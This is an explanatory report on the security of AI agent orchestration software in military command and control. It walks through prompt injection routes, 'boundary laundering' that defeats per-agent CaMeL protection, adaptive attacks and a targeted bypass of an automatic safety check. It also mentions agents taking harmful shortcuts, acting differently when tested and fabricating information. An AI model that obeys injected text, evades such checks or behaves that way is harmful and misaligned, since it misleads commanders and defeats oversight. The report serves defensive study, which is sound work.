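# Security of AI agent orchestration software in contested military settings

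## What the software does and where it can be attacked

AI agent orchestration software assigns tasks to several AI agents, carries messages between them and combines their results. An agent is an AI model that has tools, memory and a goal, and that takes several steps without a person directing each one. Armed forces have begun to bring this software into command and control (C2), the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. The agents read intelligence, combine it into a picture of the situation, draft plans, and pass tasks to one another and to people. Those securing the software must assume a contested environment, in which an adversary is trying to deceive, penetrate, jam or destroy the system while it is in use.

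Military staffs had AI long before they had agents, but mostly as separate aids. For example, one program recognised a ship in a radar image, another estimated its position, and an officer combined the results. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) places the shift to agents around 2022. Until then, a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, mostly took one input and gave one output. An agent built on such a model reasons, acts, looks at the result and reasons again, repeating this loop until it reaches its goal or a person steps in.

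Armed forces want agent orchestration software mainly for speed. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, traces this emphasis to John Boyd, who described combat decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Much US doctrine since then has assumed that the side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately tends to win. Drinkall also draws a distinction that matters for security, between software that only gathers and displays data, which helps staff observe and orient, and software that proposes courses of action, which influences the decision itself.

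### From a sensor to a commander's decision

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system in enough detail to follow one piece of intelligence through it.

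Suppose a drone films a truck on a road. The video is added to a very large pool of data. In 2024, the Maven deployment at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. A computer-vision model finds the truck in the video and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software shows the truck on a map together with any radar data, intercepted signals and written reports about the same place. A language model can search thousands of such detections for patterns over time, or answer the analyst's typed questions about them.

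If a user then selects the truck as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. US doctrine calls the whole sequence a kill chain. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists its six steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

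Before Maven, this took eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and people moved each detection from one to the next by hand. An assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Far fewer people probably now look at each item before it reaches the commander, and some of the people no longer involved would have noticed when an item was wrong.

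*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That averages about one target every four minutes across the whole force. The number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, on any network they are authorised to access. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), its earlier licence had covered only certain commands and a single network for secret material. Officials told Terrill's outlet that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, which is more than any staff could read, so most of those pages are processed by software without a person reading them.

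Maven is a data platform to which Palantir has added agents. Its Maven Agent Studio component gives users assistants with their own information and tools. In a Palantir demonstration, an agent took in detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps. The user figures cover the whole platform, so they are a poor guide to how many people rely on the agents.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of such decision-support systems: ingesting data, generating insights from it, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common body of knowledge, and interfacing with existing systems. An attacker will care most about the inputs and outputs. The inputs can include social media posts, which anyone can write, including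 the enemy. The outputs can include target assignments and execution orders that the software has formatted and transmitted.

### Agent Network

The United States is building a system centered on agents. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) set up a project called Agent Network in its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The project covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department launched the network publicly on 25 June 2026, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

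The software is meant to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and giving a commander options. In the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with three regional headquarters: Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. Of the two contractors named in the release, Palantir provides the command software that underlies Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company led by veterans and former intelligence professionals, provides the orchestration technology. MeriTalk adds that the first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that officials want one common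 network of agents instead of separate tools built by each unit.

According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every decision. This limit is important because it puts a person between an option and an attack. But it is narrower than it may sound, because the agents still determine which of many thousands of developments reach the commander and how they are worded. An adversary who cannot make the system fire anything might still influence which options appear or are left out, and how urgent each one looks. Because options arrive in seconds, the commander may have little time to check where they came from.

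The department had yet to carry out testing when it made its announcement, which promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding. Other parts of the department are also deploying agents, and supervising them is already a concern. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

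### Comparable systems in other countries

Several other armed forces already use AI decision support in war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which gather and sort intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. The CSET study does not report that several agents pass work to one another inside these systems.

Drinkall describes an American prototype, Thunderforge, that comes closer to the multi-agent pattern. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded the project in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Its designers want it to take in operational data, draft plans and orders, and test courses of action in automated wargames. They planned to start with the Indo-Pacific and European commands.

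The public record on China mostly covers ambitions, purchases and unveilings. In August 2026 China presented an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), which relayed a report from the South China Morning Post. The unveiling is weaker evidence than use in the field would be. Defense One (2025) described Aiwu LLM+, from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University, which combines language models with data analysis to plan tasks inside command systems. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the People's Liberation Army has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work, and that the army and China's defence industry have very likely adapted foreign and domestic language models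 for this purpose.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* draws on thousands of procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, many of them for decision support and data fusion. A request shows what an officer wanted and had money to ask for, but it doesn't prove that anyone delivered the system. Chinese military writers give much the same assurance as the Pentagon. According to War on the Rocks, they repeatedly state in the army's official newspaper that machines may draft options but the human commander keeps final authority.

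The proposal by Braga and colleagues for the Brazilian armed forces has no prototype, but it publicly describes how the parts of such a system would fit together. A coordinating agent, called the orchestration core, receives a request from a commander or staff officer, splits it into subtasks and assigns these to specialised agents. Each specialised agent can use only some of the tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems.

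The Brazilian design also limits what an agent may do according to the kind of work. In administrative work, an agent may search and consolidate non-sensitive data fairly freely, but it produces only reports. At the operational level, it may correlate data and propose courses of action, which the operational commander must approve. In tactical use, it may see live sensor data but can only raise alerts and make suggestions. Braga and colleagues would judge a future prototype partly by how often people override it and how long approval takes. These are sensible measures, because requiring approval protects very little if the approver immediately accepts everything.

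### An invented planning cell

An invented example shows where an enemy can get in. A planning cell at a regional headquarters is made up of five agents and a human commander, and it matches no fielded system.

The reader agent opens reports, captured papers, messages from allies and public web pages, and writes short summaries of them. The fusion agent combines the summaries with sensor data into a picture of who is where. The planner drafts courses of action from that picture. The checker compares each draft with the sources, the rules of engagement and the forces available. The tasking agent can send orders to units, but is supposed to do so only after the commander approves.

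This invented cell receives a two-page report that the enemy has moved an air-defence battery into a village. The reader agent cuts the report to three lines. The fusion agent matches those lines to a faint radar signal and puts the battery on the map. The planner moves a supply convoy and its helicopter escort to a road farther south, and the checker finds no conflict with the rules. The commander sees a map, a paragraph of reasons and a button. When the commander presses the button, the tasking agent sends the new route to the transport company, although nobody in the headquarters has read the original report.

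An adversary can reach this invented cell in nine places:

- Documents come first, because the reader agent takes in text that the enemy may have written, including text placed there so that the agent follows it as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.
- Sensor feeds can carry decoys and false signals, so that the fusion agent maps a battery that does not exist or misses one that does.
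- Messages between agents pass over a network, where an intruder could read, alter, replay or forge them.
- Memory keeps notes from one day to the next, and a false note can go on shaping plans long after the document that planted it has gone.
- Tools, such as the planner's route calculator, can contain flaws or send hostile text back to the agent that called them.
- Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, let a thief rehearse attacks on a private copy and let a saboteur change the model itself.
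- Suppliers provide the models, the software and its updates, so an enemy inside one of those companies can arrive through a delivery that the headquarters trusts.
- Links by radio, satellite and cable connect the cell to its sensors and units, and an enemy can jam or cut them.
- Computing runs every agent, and an enemy can overload the servers with work, cut their power or destroy them.

Some of these openings are inherent in what the software does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to wider use of decision support is access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets at individual units. Their first recommendation is to open up that data. Braga and colleagues warn that each new access granted to an agent also adds an attack surface. Both appear to be right, so a cell that becomes more useful will usually become more exposed to attack.

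Suppliers and computing are weak points for reasons largely unrelated to agents. Maven's language features ran on Claude, a model from Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell into a dispute over contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliges the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that by May the department had agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No enemy was involved, but the dispute shows how much of a command system can depend on one supplier. Using more suppliers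 reduces that dependence but gives a hostile intelligence service more companies to target.

Secure computing is scarce too. In the remarks Harper reported, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called it one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. This scarcity makes the loss of any one secure server more damaging.

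### What an attacker wants

Attacks on such a system have four aims: to steer, deceive, steal or disable. Steering means making the agents do something the attacker has chosen, such as sending the invented cell's convoy down a particular road. Deceiving means leading the agents and the commander to a false conclusion while every agent works as its designers intended. Stealing means copying plans, sources or models. Disabling means stopping the cell from working, or making its staff distrust the system so much that they switch it off.

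People often confuse steering with deceiving because both can arrive in the same report. A report that hides an instruction to the reader agent is an attempt to steer, while an ordinary-looking report of a battery that was never in the village is an attempt to deceive. A filter that looks for instructions will not catch the false report. Either attack may send the convoy down the same road, but the staff would need quite different defences against each.

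Combining agents also creates problems that no single agent has. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) traces these to coordination, negotiation and delegation, which change where an attacker can get in and how the system fails. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a commercial case in which a safety check of either of two agents would find only routine customer tickets and routine refunds, but the agents' combined actions cause harm. The invented cell could fail in the same way. Its reader agent accurately summarises a false report, its planner makes a sensible plan from the summary, and its tasking agent sends an order that the commander did approve.

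*SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works in the field, argues that security depends on whether an attacker's influence can cross from one party to another, and on what data and authority it can still reach after crossing. The review also cautions that a weakness shown in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems. This caution applies especially to military software, because outside researchers have never been able to test most of it.

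### Five categories of risk

The closest thing to official advice on the subject is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It sorts the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

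Privilege risks come from agents that have more access than their work needs. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses inherits all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. In the invented cell, the tasking agent is the obvious concern because only it can send orders.

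Design and configuration risks are mistakes that builders make before anyone attacks. A system may check permissions only at start-up, or it may separate its agents so poorly that an intruder in one can move to another. Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with the access it has. It may take a harmful shortcut to its goal, such as blocking security updates to keep a server running without interruption. It may act differently when it detects a test. An attacker may also manipulate it through prompt injection or by corrupting its model's training data.

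Structural risks come from the connections between agents. If one agent under strain fabricates information and the next uses it as fact, the error spreads through the system with no single fault to repair. The invented cell is vulnerable to this because its agents work in sequence, each building on the previous agent's output.

The agencies' examples deal with procurement, customer support, software updates and payments, and do not cover wartime attacks such as jamming a satellite link or bombing a server room. Even so, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, belongs to the same department that launched Agent Network a month later, so the American government is now divided over whether to field such systems.

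Accountability risks arise because an outcome can depend on many small decisions by different agents, whose logs may be scattered, enormous or hard to interpret. In peacetime this is mainly a problem for auditors. But suppose the invented cell's convoy drives into an ambush. The reader agent may have dropped a caveat from the report, the radar signal may have been a decoy, someone may have altered a message on the network, or the planner may have chosen badly. The commander has to decide within the hour whether to trust the next plan, and the right decision depends on which of these happened.

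## Keeping hostile text from steering the agents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text. In the invented planning cell, the reader agent gets an instruction to summarise a report, followed by the report. If a sentence in the report is written as an order, nothing in the sequence reliably shows that it came from the enemy rather than headquarters.

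In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone contrasts language models with ordinary programming. Each expression in a programming language has one meaning, and a programmer can point the computer to a file without turning the file's contents into commands. A language model accepts instructions, data, questions and gibberish through the same prompt and produces text in response to all of them. Freestone regards this as a break with all earlier software.

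Military communication has long had a similar weakness. An enemy can send false commands over a radio network, and even a genuine order can mislead if it is vague, as happened at the charge of the Light Brigade. Armies responded with standard vocabularies, fixed formats for orders and reading orders back to the sender. Freestone thinks that some of these measures would make agents safer, but that agents would remain unsuited to high-stakes tasks even if they became as reliable as people talking to each other.

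The weakness is hard to remove because it comes from the ability that makes the models useful. A model trained to continue patterns in enormous amounts of text can follow an order in almost any wording because the order resembles that text, and an injected order resembles it too. Database programmers had a comparable problem and largely solved it by sending commands and values separately, but a language model has only one input for both. The headquarters also cannot delete every sentence that gives an order, because the reader agent should pass some of them on, such as an ally's request to move a convoy by six o'clock or a captured enemy order.

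Freestone would still let language models summarise, query and translate, as low-stakes work. That seems too permissive for a chain of agents. The invented cell's reader agent only summarises, but its summary goes straight to the fusion agent and then into a plan. Freestone also describes how a malicious prompt can copy itself from agent to agent, like a computer virus. This suggests that the stakes depend on where an agent's output goes.

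An attacker who can type to the model can inject instructions directly. A headquarters' enemy will usually have to inject them indirectly, by planting text where an agent will later read it. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the victim doing anything.

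### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to obey the user and to treat instructions inside documents, web pages and tool outputs as content rather than commands. They typically run automated attack tools against the model, keep the injected instructions that work, and retrain the model on them.

Training a model on a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two attack tools against a small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks,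 using 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy.

Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it, so the model learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks. A supplier who advertises training on thousands of attacks should therefore be able to say how many different techniques those attacks use.

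The developers' own figures show why indirect injection matters most. Cross reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 results, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 got through.

Outside tests are a better basis for comparison, because developers choose different tests for their own models. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.8 used a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and 129 browser environments of Anthropic's own. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 relied on an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to other services. A buyer would learn little about which model is safer by comparing the two documents' percentages.

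Anthropic's models have improved in 2026, though the published rates don't directly show by how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, reports gains over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection while coding, operating a computer and browsing. On Gray Swan's injection test, the reported success rates against Opus 5 were 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The second rate counts a scenario as lost if any of the 15 attacks works.

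The February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from different tests. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without added safeguards. Against an agent using a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

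So these figures don't show that the rate fell from 17.8% to 0.2% in five months. The February figures do show how much the setting matters, because attacks on the same model never succeeded in one test and usually succeeded in another. The invented cell's reader agent, which opens web pages and captured papers from anywhere, is probably more like the graphical agent than the coding one.

Attack success rates vary as much between models as between settings. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for many developers' models, using attacks from public contests that have offered more than $1 million in prizes so far. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the tracker's December 2026 results, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models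 had slightly higher rates. Attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. The tracker now uses version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, so these rates may not be comparable with the earlier 2.0% for Opus 5.

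Armed forces can run an open-weight model on their own servers, without a link to a commercial data centre, and no supplier can withdraw it. But the open models in these results were far easier to hijack, and an enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on them.

No leading model has yet resisted every attack in a large contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition that Gray Swan designed with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, all of which failed at least once. Participants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. Concealment matters greatly in the invented cell because the commander never sees the original reports.

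### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An enemy can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, that chance is about 3% after 15 attempts and about 86% after 1,000. An enemy could easily hide 1,000 documents in the 6 million pages that Maven processes each day.

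The measured rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, lower than the formula's 3%, most likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that attackers can break only one scenario in 30, with a 6% chance on each attempt. These invented numbers give the reported averages of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. After 1,000 attempts, the attackers would have broken that one scenario, or 3.3% of the total, instead of the formula's 86%.

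The Opus 4.6 figures fit this explanation. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but attackers facing no safeguards succeeded only 78.6% of the time. Some situations evidently resisted every attack in that test. Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the formula predicts when the attempts are similar.

A state adversary, however, can choose the weakest point in the system, learn from each failure and write attacks that no contest has produced, rather than repeat similar attempts. If it has a copy of the model's weights, it can do this without the headquarters seeing it. It also needs only one success that matters, such as diverting a convoy, whereas a benchmark weights all scenarios equally and averages the results.

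Some circumstances favour the defender. The enemy may never learn whether a planted document reached an agent, a failed attempt may alert the staff, and a hijacked agent's plan must still pass the checker and the commander. Neither the 3.3% nor the 86% is a forecast. A low rate is still worth having because it removes crude attacks and makes a capable enemy work harder, but the headquarters also needs a defence that holds when hostile text has steered a model.

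### Fixing the steps before reading the data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, limits what an agent can do if text fools a model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Simon Willison's proposal to divide the agent's work between two models. One model plans without ever seeing untrusted data, and the other reads that data but cannot use tools.

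Suppose the commander of the invented cell types a request to summarise today's reports on the southern road and send the summary to the transport company. A CaMeL agent would handle it as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, and nothing else.
2. It writes a short program in the Python language that fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the summary to the transport company.
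3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the reports in a variable whose contents the planning model cannot see.
4. The quarantined model reads the reports and returns a summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether policy allows this use. It might, for example, refuse to send material from a secret source to a unit without clearance.

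Suppose one report contains an instruction to send the convoy schedule to an outside address. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no means of sending anything, and no line of the program mentions the address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data cannot introduce actions that the trusted request did not provide for. The interpreter enforces this property, so it holds however persuasive the hostile text is.

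Even with this protection, hostile text can still change what the quarantined model writes. If an injected sentence causes that model to leave the air-defence battery out of its summary, the program will send a false summary to the right company. The interpreter's policies can stop a summary from going to the wrong recipient but cannot check whether it is true. The request itself must also be trustworthy. If a commander pastes a paragraph from a captured document into it, the enemy's text reaches the planning model.

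The design suits tasking better than planning. The tasking agent does nearly the same work every time: it takes an approved order, formats it, sends it and records the reply. In planning, a good staff officer decides what to look at next after reading the first report, but a CaMeL agent has to provide for such choices in its program before it has seen any report.

### Labels that travel with information

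Other designs rely less on a fixed program and more on labels. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers described in 2025, attaches two labels to each piece of information. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. When the software combines two pieces, the result takes the lower integrity and the stricter confidentiality, so a summary of one trusted report and one public web page counts as untrusted. Ordinary software checks the labels before each action, and the model cannot override the check.

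A FIDES planner can pass a document along as a variable without reading it, much as CaMeL does. If the planner reads the document, its context takes on the document's label, and the software blocks any action that requires a trusted context. The planner can also have a separate model answer a narrow question about the document, such as whether it mentions a bridge. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong, but it is too short to contain a hidden instruction.

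SafeFlow, another proposal from 2025, extends labels to everything that agents, tools and users exchange. It also logs each change before making it, a practice borrowed from databases, so that the system can undo the work if something goes wrong. That would help the invented cell if its staff discovered on Thursday that a false note had entered an agent's memory on Monday.

Armed forces marked papers by secrecy long before they used computers, so confidentiality labels should be familiar to them. Integrity labels are likely to cause more trouble, because nearly everything a planning cell knows about the enemy comes from sources the enemy could have influenced. Under a strict rule, the fusion agent's whole map would soon count as untrusted, and no order could depend on it. Someone must therefore have the authority to raise the material's integrity label after checking it. In the invented cell,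 that would be the commander or an analyst.

### Why secure agents can form an insecure hierarchy

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection fails when several CaMeL agents work together.

They studied hierarchies in which a parent agent calls child agents as it would call tools, and each child treats its parent as its user. In one test, an orchestrator had a database agent fetch information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside address.

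Neither the orchestrator nor the database agent changed its program, but the orchestrator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated that request as trusted, followed the planted instruction in it, and wrote a program that also sent the data outside. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

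They also proved that the problem is general, under these assumptions:

- The system is a hierarchy with more than one agent, and at least one tool returns untrusted data.
- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent use the tool and return the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools, which may be the same tool twice, some request makes the agent use one and then use the other with an input that depends on the first result. Calling a child agent counts as using a tool.

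Given these assumptions, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property.

The invented cell can illustrate the proof if the planner sits at the top and calls the other four agents. In the first of two cases, the agent with the untrusted tool has a child. If the planner uses a route calculator that can return hostile text, some request will make it run the calculator and then include the result in an instruction to the tasking agent. The tasking agent then plans its actions from text that an enemy may have written.

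In the other case, the agent with the untrusted tool has a parent. The reader agent opens reports and returns what it finds to its parent, the planner. For some requests, the planner will call the reader again with an instruction based on that answer, such as to find more about the place the report named. The reader's planning model, which never saw the report, then receives words from it as an instruction from the planner. One of the two cases must apply, because in a hierarchy of two or more agents each agent has a parent or a child.

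The theorem shows that at least one request exposes the system, not that most requests do or that most attacks succeed. Protecting each agent separately still helps a good deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried a known attack that uses public data to trick a database agent into opening a private database, and CaMeL on the individual agents stopped it in all five trials.

The theorem does not apply to a system that breaks one of its assumptions, for example by using a single agent, reading only trusted data, or limiting the parent to a fixed list of requests with no free text. An intelligence cell can hardly restrict itself to trusted data. The paper's own solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels, one for the parent's instruction, which the child's planning model reads, and one for data in sealed variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a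 tool's output and keeps the record of where each piece of data came from as the data passes between agents.

The theorem does not directly cover the invented cell as first described, because the cell passes work along a line rather than up and down a hierarchy. Laundering could still occur at any handover where one agent's output becomes the next agent's instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a public set of office tasks. They tested each of five models on 949 attacked task instances. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of instances without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering.

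Two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in only 1.5% of instances and against GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark. For a headquarters with a recent model, the main reason to use multi-CaMeL is therefore the guarantee, since few of the benchmark's attacks succeed even without it.

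The guarantee makes the agents somewhat less useful. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, individual CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a program before they see the data.

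Under Multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. If the hypothetical cell's program sends the convoy south whenever a report places a battery in the village, a false report will still send it south.

### Several partial defences together

Many organisations will prefer to add protections to the agents they already have. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested this approach on six agents that analysed financial documents. They wrote 50 attacks for each of 14 types, ran them on three models from 2024 and recorded the highest success rate. At the start, the agents had only written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests. The researchers then added four defences, separately and together:

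- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message.
- Boundary checks inspect everything that enters or leaves an agent for instructions and unexpected formats.
- Restricted tool access gives each agent only the tools for its role.
- Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns of messages between agents.

The table gives the share of attack attempts in which an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

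| Defence | Through user input | Through tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With restricted tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

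Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the four categories by their number of attack types gives the same starting rate but a final rate of 3.2%, so the published 4.2% is either a slip or comes from a calculation they do not explain. Either way, message signing did nothing against documents, and boundary checks did nothing against messages between agents, so a headquarters that bought only one of them would leave a main route open.

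The delay is small. Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and boundary checks take 12, so over 15 messages they add 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. Anomaly detection adds no delay because it runs alongside the work, but this means it may raise the alarm after an order has gone out. The boundary checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. At that rate, if a cell exchanged 1,000 harmless messages a day, about 23 would be held up, possibly including an urgent one.

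The result for message signing deserves some suspicion, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. If a hostile report has misled the reader agent, the agent will sign the misleading summary with its own valid key. In the laundering attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated, every message came from the proper sender. The fall from 31% to 2.8% probably means that most of the test's attacks between agents relied on forging or imitating messages, which an enemy who gets in through documents does not need to do.

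### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Paul and Nandy revised their attacks until they could get past the agents' written instructions, but reused the same 50 attacks of each type when they added the stronger defences. The attacks were therefore adapted to the defence behind the 31.2% figure but not to those behind the 4.2% figure. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, which found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against the best defences.

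The gap between ready-made and adaptive attacks also appears when the same researchers test both. PIPETTE, the defence built in the retraining experiment, rewards its attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. According to Help Net Security, ready-made injections succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on AgentDojo. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. Those tasks were harder to defend than the average, so adaptation alone does not explain the increase. The defence still did well for a small model, and the protected agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

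Another filter in the same experiments, PromptGuard, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE under one type of attack. But it discarded every document it flagged, and the agent then finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. An enemy could therefore also use prompt injection to keep true and useful information from a headquarters, by adding an obvious hostile instruction to a page so that the filter discards it.

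A system that resists every injection in one test can still fail against an attack designed for it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful injection. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. The attack arranged the agent's surroundings so that the agent ran the attacker's code while trying to finish an innocent task, and it contained no harmful order.

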